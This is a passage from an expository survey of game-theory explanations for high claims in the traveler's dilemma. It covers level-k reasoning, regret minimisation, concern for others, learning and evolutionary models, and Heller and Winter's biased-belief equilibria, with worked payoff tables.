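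The top claim is harder to explain with the model outside Goeree and Holt's game. In Baader and Vostroknutov's experiment at Maastricht, with a bonus of 10 tokens, the first step is worth €1.90 by the same formula, yet at least two in five students claimed the maximum. It seems unlikely that all of them would have found noticing the advantage of 99 over 100 too much effort for €1.90.

Since the costs can take almost any shape, the two treatments of the traveler's dilemma illustrate the model more than they test it. Alaoui and Penta tested it more strictly on other games from Goeree and Holt's paper. They set one number, the share of less sophisticated players, at 32% to fit a single version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. They then predicted behaviour in the remaining versions and in a coordination game. In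 one version of the coordination game, the model predicted that 34% of pairs would reach the better outcome, and 32% did. For these games, though, Alaoui and Penta assumed that people's anchors are spread evenly over all the choices, whereas in their traveler's dilemma example everybody starts from 300.

### Regret and settling for second best

A player who has no idea what the other will do might try to limit her possible regret, which is how much more she would have been paid for the best reply to the other player's claim. In *Iterated Regret Minimization*, Halpern and Pass suppose that each player chooses the claim whose largest possible regret is smallest. They argue that this suits a game played once, in which the players cannot know each other's strategies.

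In Basu's version, claims run from $2 to $100 and R = 2. Lucy can regret claiming too little or too much. If she claims $50 and Pete claims $100, she gets $52 when she could have had $101 by claiming $99, so her regret is $49. In general, her regret from claiming too little can be as high as 99 − x dollars, where x is her claim. Her regret from claiming too much is at most $3. If Pete claims less than she does, she gets his claim minus $2, when undercutting him by $1 would have earned her his claim plus $1. (If he claims $2, she cannot undercut him, and her regret is only $2.) The largest possible regret is therefore $3 for any claim from $96 to $100, and it grows as the claim gets lower, reaching $97 for a claim of $2.

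If both players accept this reasoning, only the claims from 96 to 100 remain, and Lucy can work out her regrets again within that smaller game. The table shows these regrets in dollars.

| Lucy claims | Pete claims 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **2** |
| 98 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
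| 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Only 97 survives. Halpern and Pass point out that 97 was also the most profitable claim against the game theorists in Becker and colleagues' experiment, but its profitability doesn't show how anyone chose a claim.

A larger bonus makes it worse to claim too much, so the surviving claim falls. For a moderate bonus R, it is 101 − 2R. Halpern and Pass put it at 2 for every bonus of 50 or more, but strictly it is 3 for bonuses from 49 to 96, because the largest regret from claiming 3 is then $96, compared with $97 from claiming 2. In Goeree and Holt's game, the procedure gives 291 with the small bonus and 180 with the large one.

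Level-1 reasoning from a uniform anchor gives almost the same predictions, 290 or 291 and 180, even though a level-1 player with that anchor weighs all of Pete's claims equally and a player who minimises regret considers only the worst cases. García-Pola (2020), in *Do people minimize regret in strategic situations?*, found that the two theories agree in a surprisingly large number of the games that experimenters have used. He worked out when this happens and designed games in which they disagree. No one systematically minimised regret in these games or in older data from guessing games. This is strong evidence against regret minimisation as a general account of how people play. Its good predictions in the traveler's dilemma do little to counter this evidence, because they support level-1 reasoning just as much.

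Regret explains the top claim better than most self-interested explanations do, but still not well enough. A player who stops after the first round has no reason to prefer either 99 or 100, since the largest regret is $3 for both. With claims from 180 to 300 and a bonus of 5, the first round leaves eleven claims, from 290 to 300. If people picked among these at random, 9% would claim 300.

*Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) also lets players fall short of the best reply, but measures the shortfall by the reply's rank rather than by the money lost. In a satisficing equilibrium, each player chooses one of her k best replies to the other's actual choice. With k = 2 and a bonus of 2, every pair of equal claims qualifies, including (100, 100), because only undercutting by one pays more than matching. The concept therefore allows high claims, but it equally allows both players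 to claim 50. Pradelski and Tarbush acknowledge that a further theory is needed to predict which equilibrium people reach.

The bonus, R, also affects which equal pairs qualify. Near the top of a wide range, R − 1 undercutting claims pay more than matching, so matching is only the fifth-best reply when R is 5. If k is 5, (300, 300) therefore qualifies in Goeree and Holt's small-bonus version. With the same k and a bonus of 180, only equal pairs of claims from 180 to 184 qualify.

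### Concern for others

A player who cares about the other's earnings can have a good reason to claim the top number. Suppose Lucy is sure that Pete will claim 300. Undercutting him with 299 gains her R − 1 and costs him R + 1. She prefers to match him if the weight she gives his money, relative to her own, is more than (R − 1)/(R + 1).

| Bonus R | Lucy's gain from undercutting by 1 | Pete's loss | Weight on Pete's money above which she matches |
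|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |
| 180 | 179 | 181 | 0.99 |

So people who care about others still respond to the size of the bonus. Someone who would give up 4 cents to spare a stranger a loss of 6 may be unwilling to give up $1.79 to spare him a loss of $1.81. With a large bonus, she also loses more if her opponent claims less than she does. Concern for others can therefore support claims of 300 when R is 5 but fail to support them when R is 180. Even when R is 5, the concern has to be strong, because she must value a dollar for a stranger at 67 cents or more of her own money.

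Baader and Vostroknutov measured such preferences directly. After the traveler's dilemma, each of their 118 students made nine choices between ways of dividing money among themselves and two other people. A quarter of the students followed maximin, choosing the division that was best for the poorest person, in at least eight of the nine choices. Another 19% chose the largest total at least that often. Only one student consistently avoided inequality.

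Of the students who had claimed 100, the maximum, 36% were maximin types, compared with 16% of those who had claimed less. In a regression, students who always chose the maximin division were about 55 percentage points more likely to claim 100 than those who never chose it. This is the most direct evidence that some students claim 100 out of concern for the other player, who would be penalised if undercut.

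Half of the students who claimed 100 followed neither pattern consistently, so the explanation does not cover all of them. Those who favoured the largest total were no more likely to claim 100 than others, although two claims of 100 produce the largest total in the game. Baader and Vostroknutov's theory is consistent with this. They assume that such people give the combined payment no more weight than their own, which makes them behave exactly like selfish players who face a smaller bonus. With a bonus of 10, they still gain by undercutting.

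The study also gives mixed evidence on whether people claim the maximum because they reason badly. The economics students claimed 100 less often than the other students and were better at reasoning backwards. But economics students who made more errors in the backward-reasoning game were about 25 percentage points less likely to claim 100, and errors made no significant difference among the other students.

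Selfish players can still be influenced by opponents who care about others. Becker and colleagues analysed the game theorists' claims as a game of incomplete information, in which players do not know what type of opponent they face. In Baader and Vostroknutov's account of the model, some players always claim the minimum, some always claim the maximum of 100, and the rest are selfish and want only money. Even a very small share of players who always claim 100 raises the selfish players' claims close to 100. With Becker and colleagues' numbers, selfish players claim between 94 and 99.

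A simplified calculation shows why they stop there. Suppose a fifth of the players always claim 100, as about a fifth of the experts did, and everyone else is selfish and knows this. Nobody can then rule out a claim of 100, so the deletion argument never starts. In one equilibrium, the selfish players spread their claims from 94 to 99, with 94 and 95 the most common. Each of these six claims earns $95.59 on average, while a claim of 93 would undercut everybody but earn only $95. Some selfish players claim 99 because it earns $101 against the players at 100, and this in turn makes it worthwhile for others to claim slightly less.

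Becker and colleagues found that most of the experts' strategies fall within the range their model allows, with the notable exception of claiming 2. The model assumes that some players claim 100 but does not explain why. Taken literally, it also fails to account for the effect of changing the bonus. People who always claim the maximum would have done so in both of Goeree and Holt's treatments, but many of those who claimed 300 with the small bonus switched to 180 with the large one.

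Baader and Vostroknutov filled this gap by replacing the players who automatically claim 100 with maximin players, who claim 100 only if that suits their preferences. The lowest figures for which they found an equilibrium were a 52% share of maximin players and a weight of 0.92 on the poorer player's payment, but they classified only 25% of their students as maximin types. The selfish players in that equilibrium claim between 87 and 99, whereas the students who claimed less than 100 averaged 60 if they studied economics and 43 if they did not.

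Becchetti and colleagues varied each player's bonus and penalty separately, which gives another way to examine concern for others. When only Pete's bonus and penalty rise, he loses more if Lucy undercuts him and gains more if he undercuts her. If Lucy wishes him well and expects him to make the same claim as before, she should claim at least as much as before.

Players whose own terms were low claimed less instead, so goodwill cannot explain their response. They more likely expected the other player to claim less, although a wish to come out ahead would have the same effect. When their own terms were high, the other player's terms made no significant difference. Becchetti and colleagues also found that players' forecasts did not match actual claims when the two players had different terms. This is a problem for any theory that assumes correct beliefs, including logit equilibrium. Becchetti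 and colleagues attribute most of the change in claims between treatments to risk aversion. Risk aversion fits the strong effect of a player's own penalty, but it does not explain why a player would claim the top number.

### How the explanations compare with level-1 play

The table sets out what each explanation implies for Goeree and Holt's two treatments. The entry for errors comes from the worked example above.

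| Explanation | Bonus of 180 | Bonus of 5 | Top claim more common than any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | Nearly 80% claimed 180 | Average claim 280 | Yes, 50% claimed 300 |
| Level 1, top anchor | 299 | 299 | Only if level-0 players are common |
| Level 1, uniform anchor | 180 | 290 or 291 | No |
| Logit equilibrium | 180 | Average claim 281 | No, 299 is always more common |
| Cost of thinking, starting from 300 | 180, if every step costs less than $1.80 | 296 to 300, if the fifth step costs more than 9 cents | Yes, if the first step costs many players more than 9 cents |
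| Regret, two rounds | 180 | 291 | No, though one round permits it |
| Concern for others | Low, unless the concern is nearly as strong as self-interest | 300, if the concern is strong and the player expects 300 | Yes, if many players are like this |

The effect of the bonus does little to distinguish the competing explanations. Claiming too much costs a player more when R is larger, and each explanation allows for that in some form. Level-1 reasoning does too, unless the player is certain what the other will claim. Both players are certain in this way when top anchors lead them each to claim 99 in Basu's version.

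Claims of exactly 300 are more informative. Level-1 players never make them, error-prone players make them less often than claims of 299, and players who minimise regret have no reason to single them out. The remaining explanations are that some people do not think it worth looking for a better claim and that others do not want to take money from the other player. The quick answers in Rubinstein's data suggest a lack of thought, while the choices of the maximin students at Maastricht suggest concern for the other player. Both groups probably exist, but nobody has measured the two motives in the same people with both a small and a large bonus.

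These motives can also coexist with level-1 reasoning. If enough people claim 300 for any reason, selfish players have good grounds to expect high claims and undercut them.

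## What happens with repetition and selection

In experiments with repeated play, claims fall toward the minimum when the bonus is large, but stay high or rise further when it is small. Claims can fall because a player who claims 200 and meets a claim of 199 sees that she could have earned more by claiming less. If everybody kept making small corrections like this, a group could reach the lowest claim without anyone thinking through the deletion argument.

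### Ten rounds with six bonuses

Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999), in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, had groups of about ten to twelve students play ten rounds, with claims from 80 to 200 cents. Each round paired players at random, so nobody could build trust with one partner. The bonus R was 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 or 80 cents.

With a bonus of 80, the average claim fell from about 120 in the first round to almost 80 in the last four. With a bonus of 50, it started somewhat higher and also ended near 80. With a bonus of 5, it rose from about 180 to above 190, and a bonus of 10 gave a similar pattern. With bonuses of 20 and 25, the average mostly stayed between 100 and 150, with no clear trend.

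| Bonus R | Level-1 claim, uniform anchor | Average claim at the end | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 190 | 195 | 80 |
| 10 | 180 | 186 | 80 |
| 20 | 160 | 119 | 80 |
| 25 | 150 | 138 | 80 |
| 50 | 100 | 85 | 80 |
| 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

The level-1 claims, given by M − 2R, fall as the bonus rises in much the same way as the final averages. But they are predictions for someone who has never seen an opponent's claim, and by the tenth round each player had seen nine. The final averages are above the level-1 claims for the two smallest bonuses and well below them for bonuses of 20 and 50. The uniform anchor is also inaccurate for the first round, at least with a bonus of 80, where it predicts a claim of 80 and the average was about 120.

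The final average was lower with a bonus of 20 than with 25, which no theory of the game predicts. This is probably due to chance differences between groups. Players in the same group respond to each other's claims, so a group of ten provides much less evidence than ten independent people would. The contrast between the two smallest and the two largest bonuses is too big for chance differences between groups to explain.

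### A learning model with errors

Capra and her co-authors explained these paths with a model in which players learn but make mistakes. Each player starts by thinking every claim equally likely and gives extra weight to each claim she sees an opponent make. She chooses better replies to her current belief more often than worse ones. In the first round, she is therefore a level-1 player who has a uniform anchor and makes errors.

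The same model can produce both a rise and a fall in claims. Suppose the size of the errors, μ, is 10 cents. In the first round, the average claim would be 169 with a bonus of 5 and 97 with a bonus of 80. If players keep learning until their beliefs match what others do, which is a logit equilibrium, the average rises to 181 with the bonus of 5 and falls to about 83 with the bonus of 80.

The model predicts the directions correctly but the levels less accurately. Capra and colleagues estimated errors of 8.3 cents from their data, which implies an average claim of about 183 cents when the bonus is 5 cents. Players' claims ended up averaging 12 cents more than that. As in games played once, errors don't seem to explain some of the highest claims.

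### Why experience raises some claims and lowers others

Learning can raise or lower claims, depending on how the bonus, R, compares with the spread of claims players meet. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, extends the uniform-anchor calculation to claims spread evenly between any two limits. The best reply is 2R below the upper limit, provided that is within the spread. The average claim is half the spread's width below the upper limit. The best reply is therefore above the average when R is less than a quarter of the width, and below it when R is more.

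If claims are spread over the whole range from 80 to 200, the dividing line is a bonus of about 30. Claims rose with bonuses of 5 and 10, which are far below that line, and fell with bonuses of 50 and 80, which are far above it. Bonuses of 20 and 25 are fairly close to it, which may be why claims in those groups drifted in the middle.

Claims do not stay evenly spread, however, and undercutting becomes more attractive once they bunch together. If the bonus is 5 and everyone's claims are spread evenly from 190 to 200, the best reply is 190. But a player who claims 195 instead loses less than a cent on average, and one who claims 200 loses about 4 cents. Players have little chance to notice such small differences in ten rounds. With a bonus of 80, a player who claims more than 80 when the other claims 80 earns nothing in that round, and she is likely to notice.

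A classroom game at the University of Virginia shows that a spread of claims can persist. Ten teams of two students played with the same range and a bonus of 10. The average claim was 137 in the first round and 146 in the tenth, when individual claims still ran from 110 to 200. One team opened with the equilibrium claim of 80, was matched with a team that claimed 195, and had moved up to 120 by the tenth round. The teams then played ten more rounds with a bonus of 50, and claims fell to the equilibrium of 80 after the first several.

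### Playing to win money and playing not to lose it

In *Cooperating Over Losses and Competing Over Gains*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2017) studied a game with a bonus large enough to push claims down. Students in Toulouse could claim from €3 to €8, and the bonus was €3, far more than a quarter of the range. Some played for gains. Others received €11 in cash at the start, made claims from −€8 to −€3, and paid back what they lost. Equivalent choices leave a player with the same money in both versions. A claim of −€3 corresponds to a claim of €8, because −3 + 11 = 8.

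The loss version slowed the fall in claims. In the first experiment, 66 students played five rounds, and the average claim in the last round was €3.51 for those playing for gains and the equivalent of €4.96 for those facing losses. In the second experiment, 78 students played ten rounds and could claim only multiples of 50 cents. Claims approached the equilibrium in both versions, and the two no longer differed significantly in the last two rounds.

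Separate tasks in the second experiment help explain the early difference. Students facing losses chose riskier lotteries and answered 4.2 of 8 questions about the traveler's dilemma correctly, compared with 5.9 for the others. They were no more generous when dividing money with another person. Ispano and Schwardmann therefore attribute the higher claims to greater risk tolerance and more mistakes rather than greater concern for others.

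In the last five rounds, students' attitudes to risk were no longer strongly related to their claims, but students with low quiz scores still claimed more. This fits the idea that experience removes uncertainty about opponents sooner than misunderstanding. But the students took the quiz after playing, so some may have scored well because they had already learned from the game.

Ispano and Schwardmann also fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to each round of the first experiment, allowing for attitudes to risk. In the model, level-0 players either chose at random or claimed the maximum. Among students playing for gains, the estimated average level rose from 0.31 in the first round to 1.30 in the fifth. A fixed ability to reason should not quadruple within half an hour, so after the first round the estimate reflects what people have learned about their opponents as well as how many steps of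 reasoning they can take. Among students facing losses, the estimate never rose above 0.26.

When Ispano and Schwardmann reduced the bonus to 50 cents, claims were higher in both versions. That bonus is less than a quarter of the €5 range, so if claims were spread evenly, it would be profitable to claim more than the average. The students facing losses now claimed slightly less than the others. A high claim is the sensible choice when the bonus is small, so people who make more mistakes tend to claim too little.

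### Selection among claims

Evolutionary models leave out reasoning. Each member of a population has a claim, and claims that earn more become more common, because their users leave more offspring or because others copy them. In the standard version, the replicator dynamics, a claim's share grows in proportion to how far its earnings exceed the population average.

If every claim is present at the start, this process leads to the same result as the deletion argument. Mohlin cites a 1992 proof by Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang that the replicator dynamics eliminate every strategy removed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. In the traveler's dilemma, that leaves only the lowest claim, whatever the bonus. Iyer, Reyes and Killingback (2014), in *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas*, note that people do not behave this way. Their smoothed version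 of the game, with a continuous range of claims, gives predictions in line with experiments.

In 2012, Michael Manapat, David Rand, Christina Pawlowitsch and Martin Nowak kept the original game but changed the evolutionary process. Their population is finite, so chance affects which claims spread. Individuals occasionally mutate to a random new claim, and the strength of selection determines how much earnings matter compared with luck. They proved that high claims can do well when selection is weak. More generally, selection favours high claims if R is small relative to M and low claims if R is large.

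Suppose two claims compete in a large population and selection is weak. The claim that earns more when both are equally common then has the better chance of taking over. With a bonus of R = 2, the claims 99 and 100 average $100 and $98.50, so 99 has the advantage. But the claims 50 and 100 average $51 and $74. Players who claim 100 earn less than those who claim 50 when the two meet, but they earn enough with each other to have the higher average. In general, the higher claim has the advantage when the gap between the claims is more than 2R.

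A claim of 100 therefore loses only to its nearest rivals. If mutations are rare, so that claims usually compete in pairs, its overall success depends on its average advantage over all the others. For a claim x, that average is

(x − c)(1 − 4R/n),

where c is the midpoint of the range and n is the number of possible claims. When R is less than n/4, claims above the midpoint do better than those below it, and when R is more than n/4, the reverse is true. The limit is just under 25 in Basu's version and about 30 in Capra and colleagues' experiment, the same as for a player who learns from an even spread of claims.

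The formula also ranks 100 above 99 in Basu's version, even though 99 weakly dominates it. 99 wins in direct competition, but 100 does a dollar better against each of the 97 claims below them both. This ranking is unusual, since neither level-1 reasoning nor logit equilibrium can make the top claim the most common. But the formula does not explain why half of the players choose 100, because all claims remain almost equally common under weak selection. Stronger selection increases the differences, but it also makes it harder for a rare high claim to spread among low ones.

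If mutations are frequent instead, claims stay close to evenly spread, and the most successful claim is M − 2R or the one just above it. A level-1 player with a uniform anchor would choose the same claim, although the players in this model have no beliefs.

Manapat and his co-authors reproduced claims from an experiment by adjusting two parameters of their model, the strength of selection and the mutation rate. This shows that the process could generate such claims, but not that people copy successful players, because mutation here has much the same effect as errors in the learning model, which is to maintain a variety of claims.

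Other evolutionary models also rely on variety or on departures from a large, well-mixed population. Li, Yu and Lin (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game*, found the same effect of the bonus in a model where players interact with their neighbours. Ramírez and colleagues attribute high claims to the presence of diverse and even inferior strategies. When everyone else claims 2, a player gains nothing by moving to 3, but a few claims of 100 make it worthwhile to jump straight to 99.

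### Levels 0, 1 and 2 in one population

Selection can also act on how people reason. The table shows what a player of each level earns against each kind of opponent in Basu's version of the game, with a bonus of 2 and a top anchor.

| Player | Against level 0 | Against level 1 | Against level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (claims 100) | $100 | $97 | $96 |
| Level 1 (claims 99) | $101 | $99 | $96 |
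| Level 2 (claims 98) | $100 | $100 | $98 |

Level-1 players earn the most against naive opponents and never earn less than naive players. But against level-2 players, they get $96 and their opponents get $100. Whether it pays to be level 1 therefore depends on who else is in the population.

| Shares of levels 0, 1 and 2 | Level 0 earns | Level 1 earns | Level 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | $99.35 | **$100.45** | $99.90 |
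| 40%, 40%, 20% | $98.00 | $99.20 | **$99.60** |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | $96.70 | $97.40 | **$98.80** |

Level 1 does better than level 2 only if the share of naive players is greater than the share of level 1 plus twice the share of level 2. Where nearly everyone is naive, level-1 players prosper and become more common, which gives level-2 players more level-1 players to undercut. Eventually everyone is level 2 and earns $98, $2 less than if all had remained naive. A level-3 player who claims $97 could then earn $99, and the undercutting would continue.

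The turning point comes earlier when the bonus is larger. With R = 10, level 1 earns more than level 2 only if naive players outnumber level-1 players by more than nine to one, even when hardly anyone is level 2. With R = 2, level 1 keeps its advantage longer, and the differences in earnings are so small that selection would act slowly.

### When low levels survive

Mohlin analysed this kind of competition with a uniform anchor and a cognitive hierarchy, and showed that most of his results also hold for plain level-k. If players cannot tell how far others reason, selection in the traveler's dilemma eliminates everyone who reasons too little to reach the equilibrium, as long as some players reason far enough to reach it. If nobody does, the highest level present takes over.

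An equilibrium player may still fail to spread in such a population. If everyone is level 2 and claims 98, a newcomer who always claims 2 earns only $4 and does not spread, but a level-3 newcomer, who thinks one step further than the rest, does.

Low levels can survive in the traveler's dilemma if more sophisticated players recognise less sophisticated ones. Mohlin assumes that a higher-level player can see a lower-level opponent's level, but not the other way round, and that two players of the same level recognise each other and play the Nash equilibrium. In Basu's version with only levels 1 and 2, a level-1 player claims 96 against a level-2 opponent, who claims 95, so the level-1 player earns $93 and the level-2 player earns $97. Two players of the same level earn $2 each.

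A rare level-1 player in this population nearly always earns $93, while level-2 players mostly meet each other and earn $2. The two levels earn the same when about 49% of players are level 1, and the population returns to that mixture after a disturbance. Level-1 players benefit from being unable to reason as deeply as level-2 players, because their high claims give level-2 players a reason to claim high numbers too.

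Much of this advantage comes from the assumption that two players of the same level immediately drop to the lowest claim. Mohlin also tried two other assumptions about how such players behave and got similar results. But players in an anonymous experiment cannot recognise anyone's level, so the argument applies only to people who know something about each other.

Level-1 reasoning could also survive because of how it does in other games. People presumably reason in similar ways across many kinds of situation. In a simple coordination game, everyone above level 0 makes the same choice, so reasoning further gains nothing. In Hawk-Dove, where aggression is the better choice only if the other player gives way, lower levels can earn more than higher ones. A lower level that earns less in the traveler's dilemma may therefore make up the difference in other games, and it also takes less effort.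 *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012) concludes that low and high levels coexist under plausible conditions.

That conclusion depends on how accurately the best reasoners can predict. Mohlin also considered a player who knows how the whole population behaves and makes the best reply. If levels are hidden and such foresight takes no extra resources, the population ends up at a Nash equilibrium, which in the traveler's dilemma means the lowest claim. He argues that such a player might never evolve, because brains take a lot of resources and evolution proceeds in small steps.

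Earlier work had shown that players who reason better need not drive out those who reason worse. Stahl (1993), in *Evolution of Smartn Players*, studied populations in which some players reason to various depths and others always use a fixed strategy. A player whose fixed strategy is the right one earns as much as one who works it out. In the traveler's dilemma, a person who claims 2 out of habit does as well as one who completes all 98 deletions. Dekel and Scotchmer, in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, found that players who make the best reply to the previous period's population need not eliminate those who inherit a strategy.

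Two later models suggest that limited reasoning can survive in other games. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, found that cooperation favours less sophisticated reasoning about others. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, studied the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share or pass and let the total grow. Players who reasoned only a few steps flourished, provided that they sometimes made mistakes and that waiting offered higher gains. Selection in this model also favoured an optimistic bias in players' expectations.

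## How distorted beliefs can make mutual claims of 99 stable

A player who is too optimistic about her opponent responds to something the opponent isn't doing, which normally costs her money. But if opponents notice how she plays and adjust, her mistake also changes what they do, and she can gain more from that change than she loses by the mistake. Heller and Winter built a theory on this idea in a 2020 paper in the American Economic Journal: Microeconomics. They apply it to the traveler's dilemma and argue that two players who both claim 99 can each do better with a certain false belief than with a true one.

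Level-1 players hold a wrong belief about their opponents, and it is puzzling that they keep it when the results could show them the error. Researchers who use level-k models usually attribute the error to the limits of human reasoning, but Heller and Winter suggest that some errors last because they increase the player's payoff.

### A false belief that pays

In the simplest case, called Cournot competition, two firms each choose a quantity between 0 and 1. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and production costs nothing. A firm that expects its rival to produce q earns the most by producing (1 − q)/2. In the only Nash equilibrium, both firms produce 1/3 and earn 1/9.

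Suppose the managers of one firm become convinced that the rival will produce nothing, and no evidence can change their minds. They produce 1/2. The rival's managers see this correctly and cut their output to 1/4. The price is then 1/4, so the deluded firm earns 1/8, which is more than 1/9, and its rival earns only 1/16.

The deluded managers are still making a mistake, given that the rival produces 1/4. They would earn 9/64 by producing 3/8, slightly more than they earn by producing 1/2. But if they saw the market accurately, the rival would not stay at 1/4. It would raise its output in response to theirs, and both firms would end up back at 1/3.

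Two firms with accurate beliefs are therefore not in a stable position, since either would gain by becoming deluded in this way. Heller and Winter show that the same outputs are stable if the managers of both firms are stubborn. If each manager is certain that the other firm will produce 1/3 and ignores any sign to the contrary, a firm that raised its output to 1/2 would earn only 1/12, because its rival would still produce 1/3.

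### Biased beliefs and the equilibria they support

A biased-belief function, ψ, turns the opponent's real strategy into the strategy a player perceives. If Pete's strategy is s, Lucy believes it is ψ(s). An undistorted function leaves the strategy as it is. A blind belief, such as the conviction that a rival will produce nothing, stays the same whatever the opponent does. Heller and Winter require the function to be continuous, so that a small change in Pete's strategy makes only a small change in what Lucy perceives.

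Two such functions, one for each player, turn the original game into a biased game, in which Lucy judges each claim x by π(x, ψ(s)), the average payment x would earn against the strategy she perceives. The biased game is in equilibrium when each player makes a best reply to the other's perceived strategy. Beliefs are compared by the real payments they lead to, which still depend on what both players actually do.

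In a biased-belief equilibrium, neither player would earn more with a different biased-belief function. To test this, we give one player, the deviator, a new function and suppose both players then settle into an equilibrium of the new biased game. This assumes the other player can tell that she is facing someone different. Because the new game may have several equilibria, Heller and Winter define three versions of the concept.

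| Version | Beliefs allowed | The deviator must fail to gain in |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Any | at least one equilibrium of the new biased game |
| Main | Monotone | at least one plausible equilibrium |
| Strong | Monotone | every equilibrium |

A belief is monotone if the player never mistakes the direction of a change in her opponent's strategy, even when she misjudges its size. When each strategy is a single number on a continuous scale, such as a price, she must not perceive a fall when the number rises. The rule is more demanding when strategies are lists of probabilities, as in the traveler's dilemma. If Pete makes one claim more often and reduces all the others in proportion, Lucy must not perceive a rise in the probability of any of those other claims.

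An equilibrium is implausible if Lucy treats Pete differently when he deviates, although she perceives no change in his strategy and could have kept playing as before. In the traveler's dilemma with a bonus of 2, for example, there is a belief under which every claim from 1 to 99 pays the same on average. If Lucy holds that belief whatever Pete does, all those claims are best replies for her. She may then claim 99 against the usual Pete and 1 against a Pete with different beliefs, even though the two look identical to her, and this threat keeps Pete from changing his beliefs.

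Heller and Winter prove a general theorem showing that the weak version can support almost any outcome by this method. The traveler's dilemma with a bonus of 2 meets the theorem's condition, so any pair of claims from 1 to 99 passes the weak test if it pays each player at least $1. The main version rules out the threat, because Lucy has no reason to punish a difference she cannot see.

Even the strong version of the theory allows the Nash equilibrium. If each player is certain that the other will claim 1, whatever the other really does, both claim 1 and neither can gain by believing something else. The remaining question is whether high claims can also be stable.

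### The belief behind two claims of 99

In Heller and Winter's version of the game, claims run from 1 to 100 and the bonus is 2. Both players have the same bias. Each perceives half of the opponent's real probability of claiming 99 as probability of claiming 100, and sees everything else as it is. If Pete's real probabilities are a<sub>1</sub>, ..., a<sub>100</sub>, Lucy perceives

(a<sub>1</sub>, ..., a<sub>98</sub>, a<sub>99</sub>/2, a<sub>99</sub>/2 + a<sub>100</sub>).

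When Pete is certain to claim 99, Lucy thinks he is equally likely to claim 99 or 100. The table shows, in dollars, the payoffs she expects from her highest claims and the payoffs she would actually get.

| Lucy claims | If Pete claims 99 | If Pete claims 100 | Average she expects | What she really gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 98 | 100 | 100 | **100** | 100 |
| 99 | 99 | 101 | **100** | 99 |
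| 100 | 97 | 100 | 98.50 | 97 |

Claims of 98 and 99 both appear to pay Lucy $100, so 99 is a best reply to the strategy she perceives. The same is true for Pete, so two claims of 99 are an equilibrium of the biased game, and each player receives $99. Heller and Winter call the bias wishful thinking because the strategy Lucy perceives would pay her at least as much as Pete's real one, whatever she claimed.

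The bias overstates only what she would get from claims of 99 and 100. It makes 99 look as good as 98, although 98 would really earn her a dollar more. The definition does not explain why she then picks 99 over 98. The tie is still essential, because it makes her sensitive to the slightest undercutting.

### Why a deviator cannot earn more than 99

Suppose Lucy keeps this belief while Pete may adopt any other. A claim of 100 is not a best reply to any strategy, real or imagined, so neither player makes it in any equilibrium of any biased game. Pete can therefore earn more than $99 only by claiming 98 when Lucy claims 99, which pays him $100. Matching her claim of 99 pays him $99, as does claiming 97 when she claims 98.

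Let q be the probability that Pete claims 98 and p the probability that he claims 99. Lucy perceives 98 with probability q, 99 with probability p/2 and 100 with probability p/2. If she claims 99 instead of 98, she expects the following changes:

- She gains $1 if Pete claims 100.
- She loses $1 if he claims 99.
- She loses $2 if he claims 98, because she no longer matches him and has to pay the bonus.
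- Her payment stays the same if he claims less than 98.

The gain and the loss of $1 are equally likely in her eyes, so they cancel and leave an expected loss of 2q. If Pete ever claims 98, however rarely, 98 looks strictly better to Lucy than 99 and she stops claiming 99. Heller and Winter conclude that Pete cannot have a positive chance of claiming 98 and still face an opponent who claims 99. His average can therefore never exceed $99.

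If Pete had accurate beliefs, he would get $1 instead of $99. He would never claim 99, because Lucy never claims 100. Lucy's bias affects only how she perceives claims of 99, so she would see his strategy accurately too. Both players would then make best replies to each other's real strategies, and the only stable outcome would be the Nash equilibrium, with $1 each.

The argument needs Lucy to mistake exactly half of Pete's claims of 99 for 100. If she mistook fewer, she would prefer to claim 98 even if Pete always claimed 99. If she mistook more, 99 would remain a best reply even if Pete sometimes claimed 98. For example, if she mistakes 60% of them, Pete can claim 98 one time in eleven and 99 otherwise without changing her best reply. He then averages $99.09. He is willing to mix the two claims if he thinks she is equally likely to claim 99 or 100.

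This deviation rules out only the strong version. The same biased game has another equilibrium in which Pete always claims 99 and earns $99, and one such equilibrium is enough for the weak and main versions. Still, the strong result for this kind of belief requires an exact degree of optimism, which real people are unlikely to have.

### A gap in the example and a way to close it

Heller and Winter describe their result as a strong equilibrium, which requires monotone beliefs, but the belief in their example does not strictly meet their definition of monotone. Suppose Pete always claims 98 and then starts to claim 99 some of the time. The definition requires the perceived probability of every claim other than 99 to stay the same or fall, but the perceived probability of 100 rises from zero. The belief is monotone in a looser sense, because higher real claims always look higher. However, Heller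 and Winter use the label "non-monotone" for a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which one choice also looks like another.

A different belief, which is not in their paper but can be checked with the payoff rule, closes the gap. Suppose Lucy gives one-third weight each to Pete's real strategy, a claim of 97 and a claim of 100. This satisfies the strict rule, because two of the three parts are fixed and the third follows Pete's real strategy. If Pete really claims 99, Lucy expects an average of $98.33 from claiming 97, 98 or 99, and less from any other claim, so 99 is again a best reply.

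Her response to undercutting depends on how 99 compares with 97. Claiming 99 instead of 97 gains her $2 if Pete claims 100, makes no difference if he claims 99, and loses her $3 if he claims 98 and $2 if he claims 97. The fixed one-third probabilities on 97 and 100 cancel, so any real probability of 97 or 98 makes 97 look better than 99, and Pete again cannot earn more than $99.

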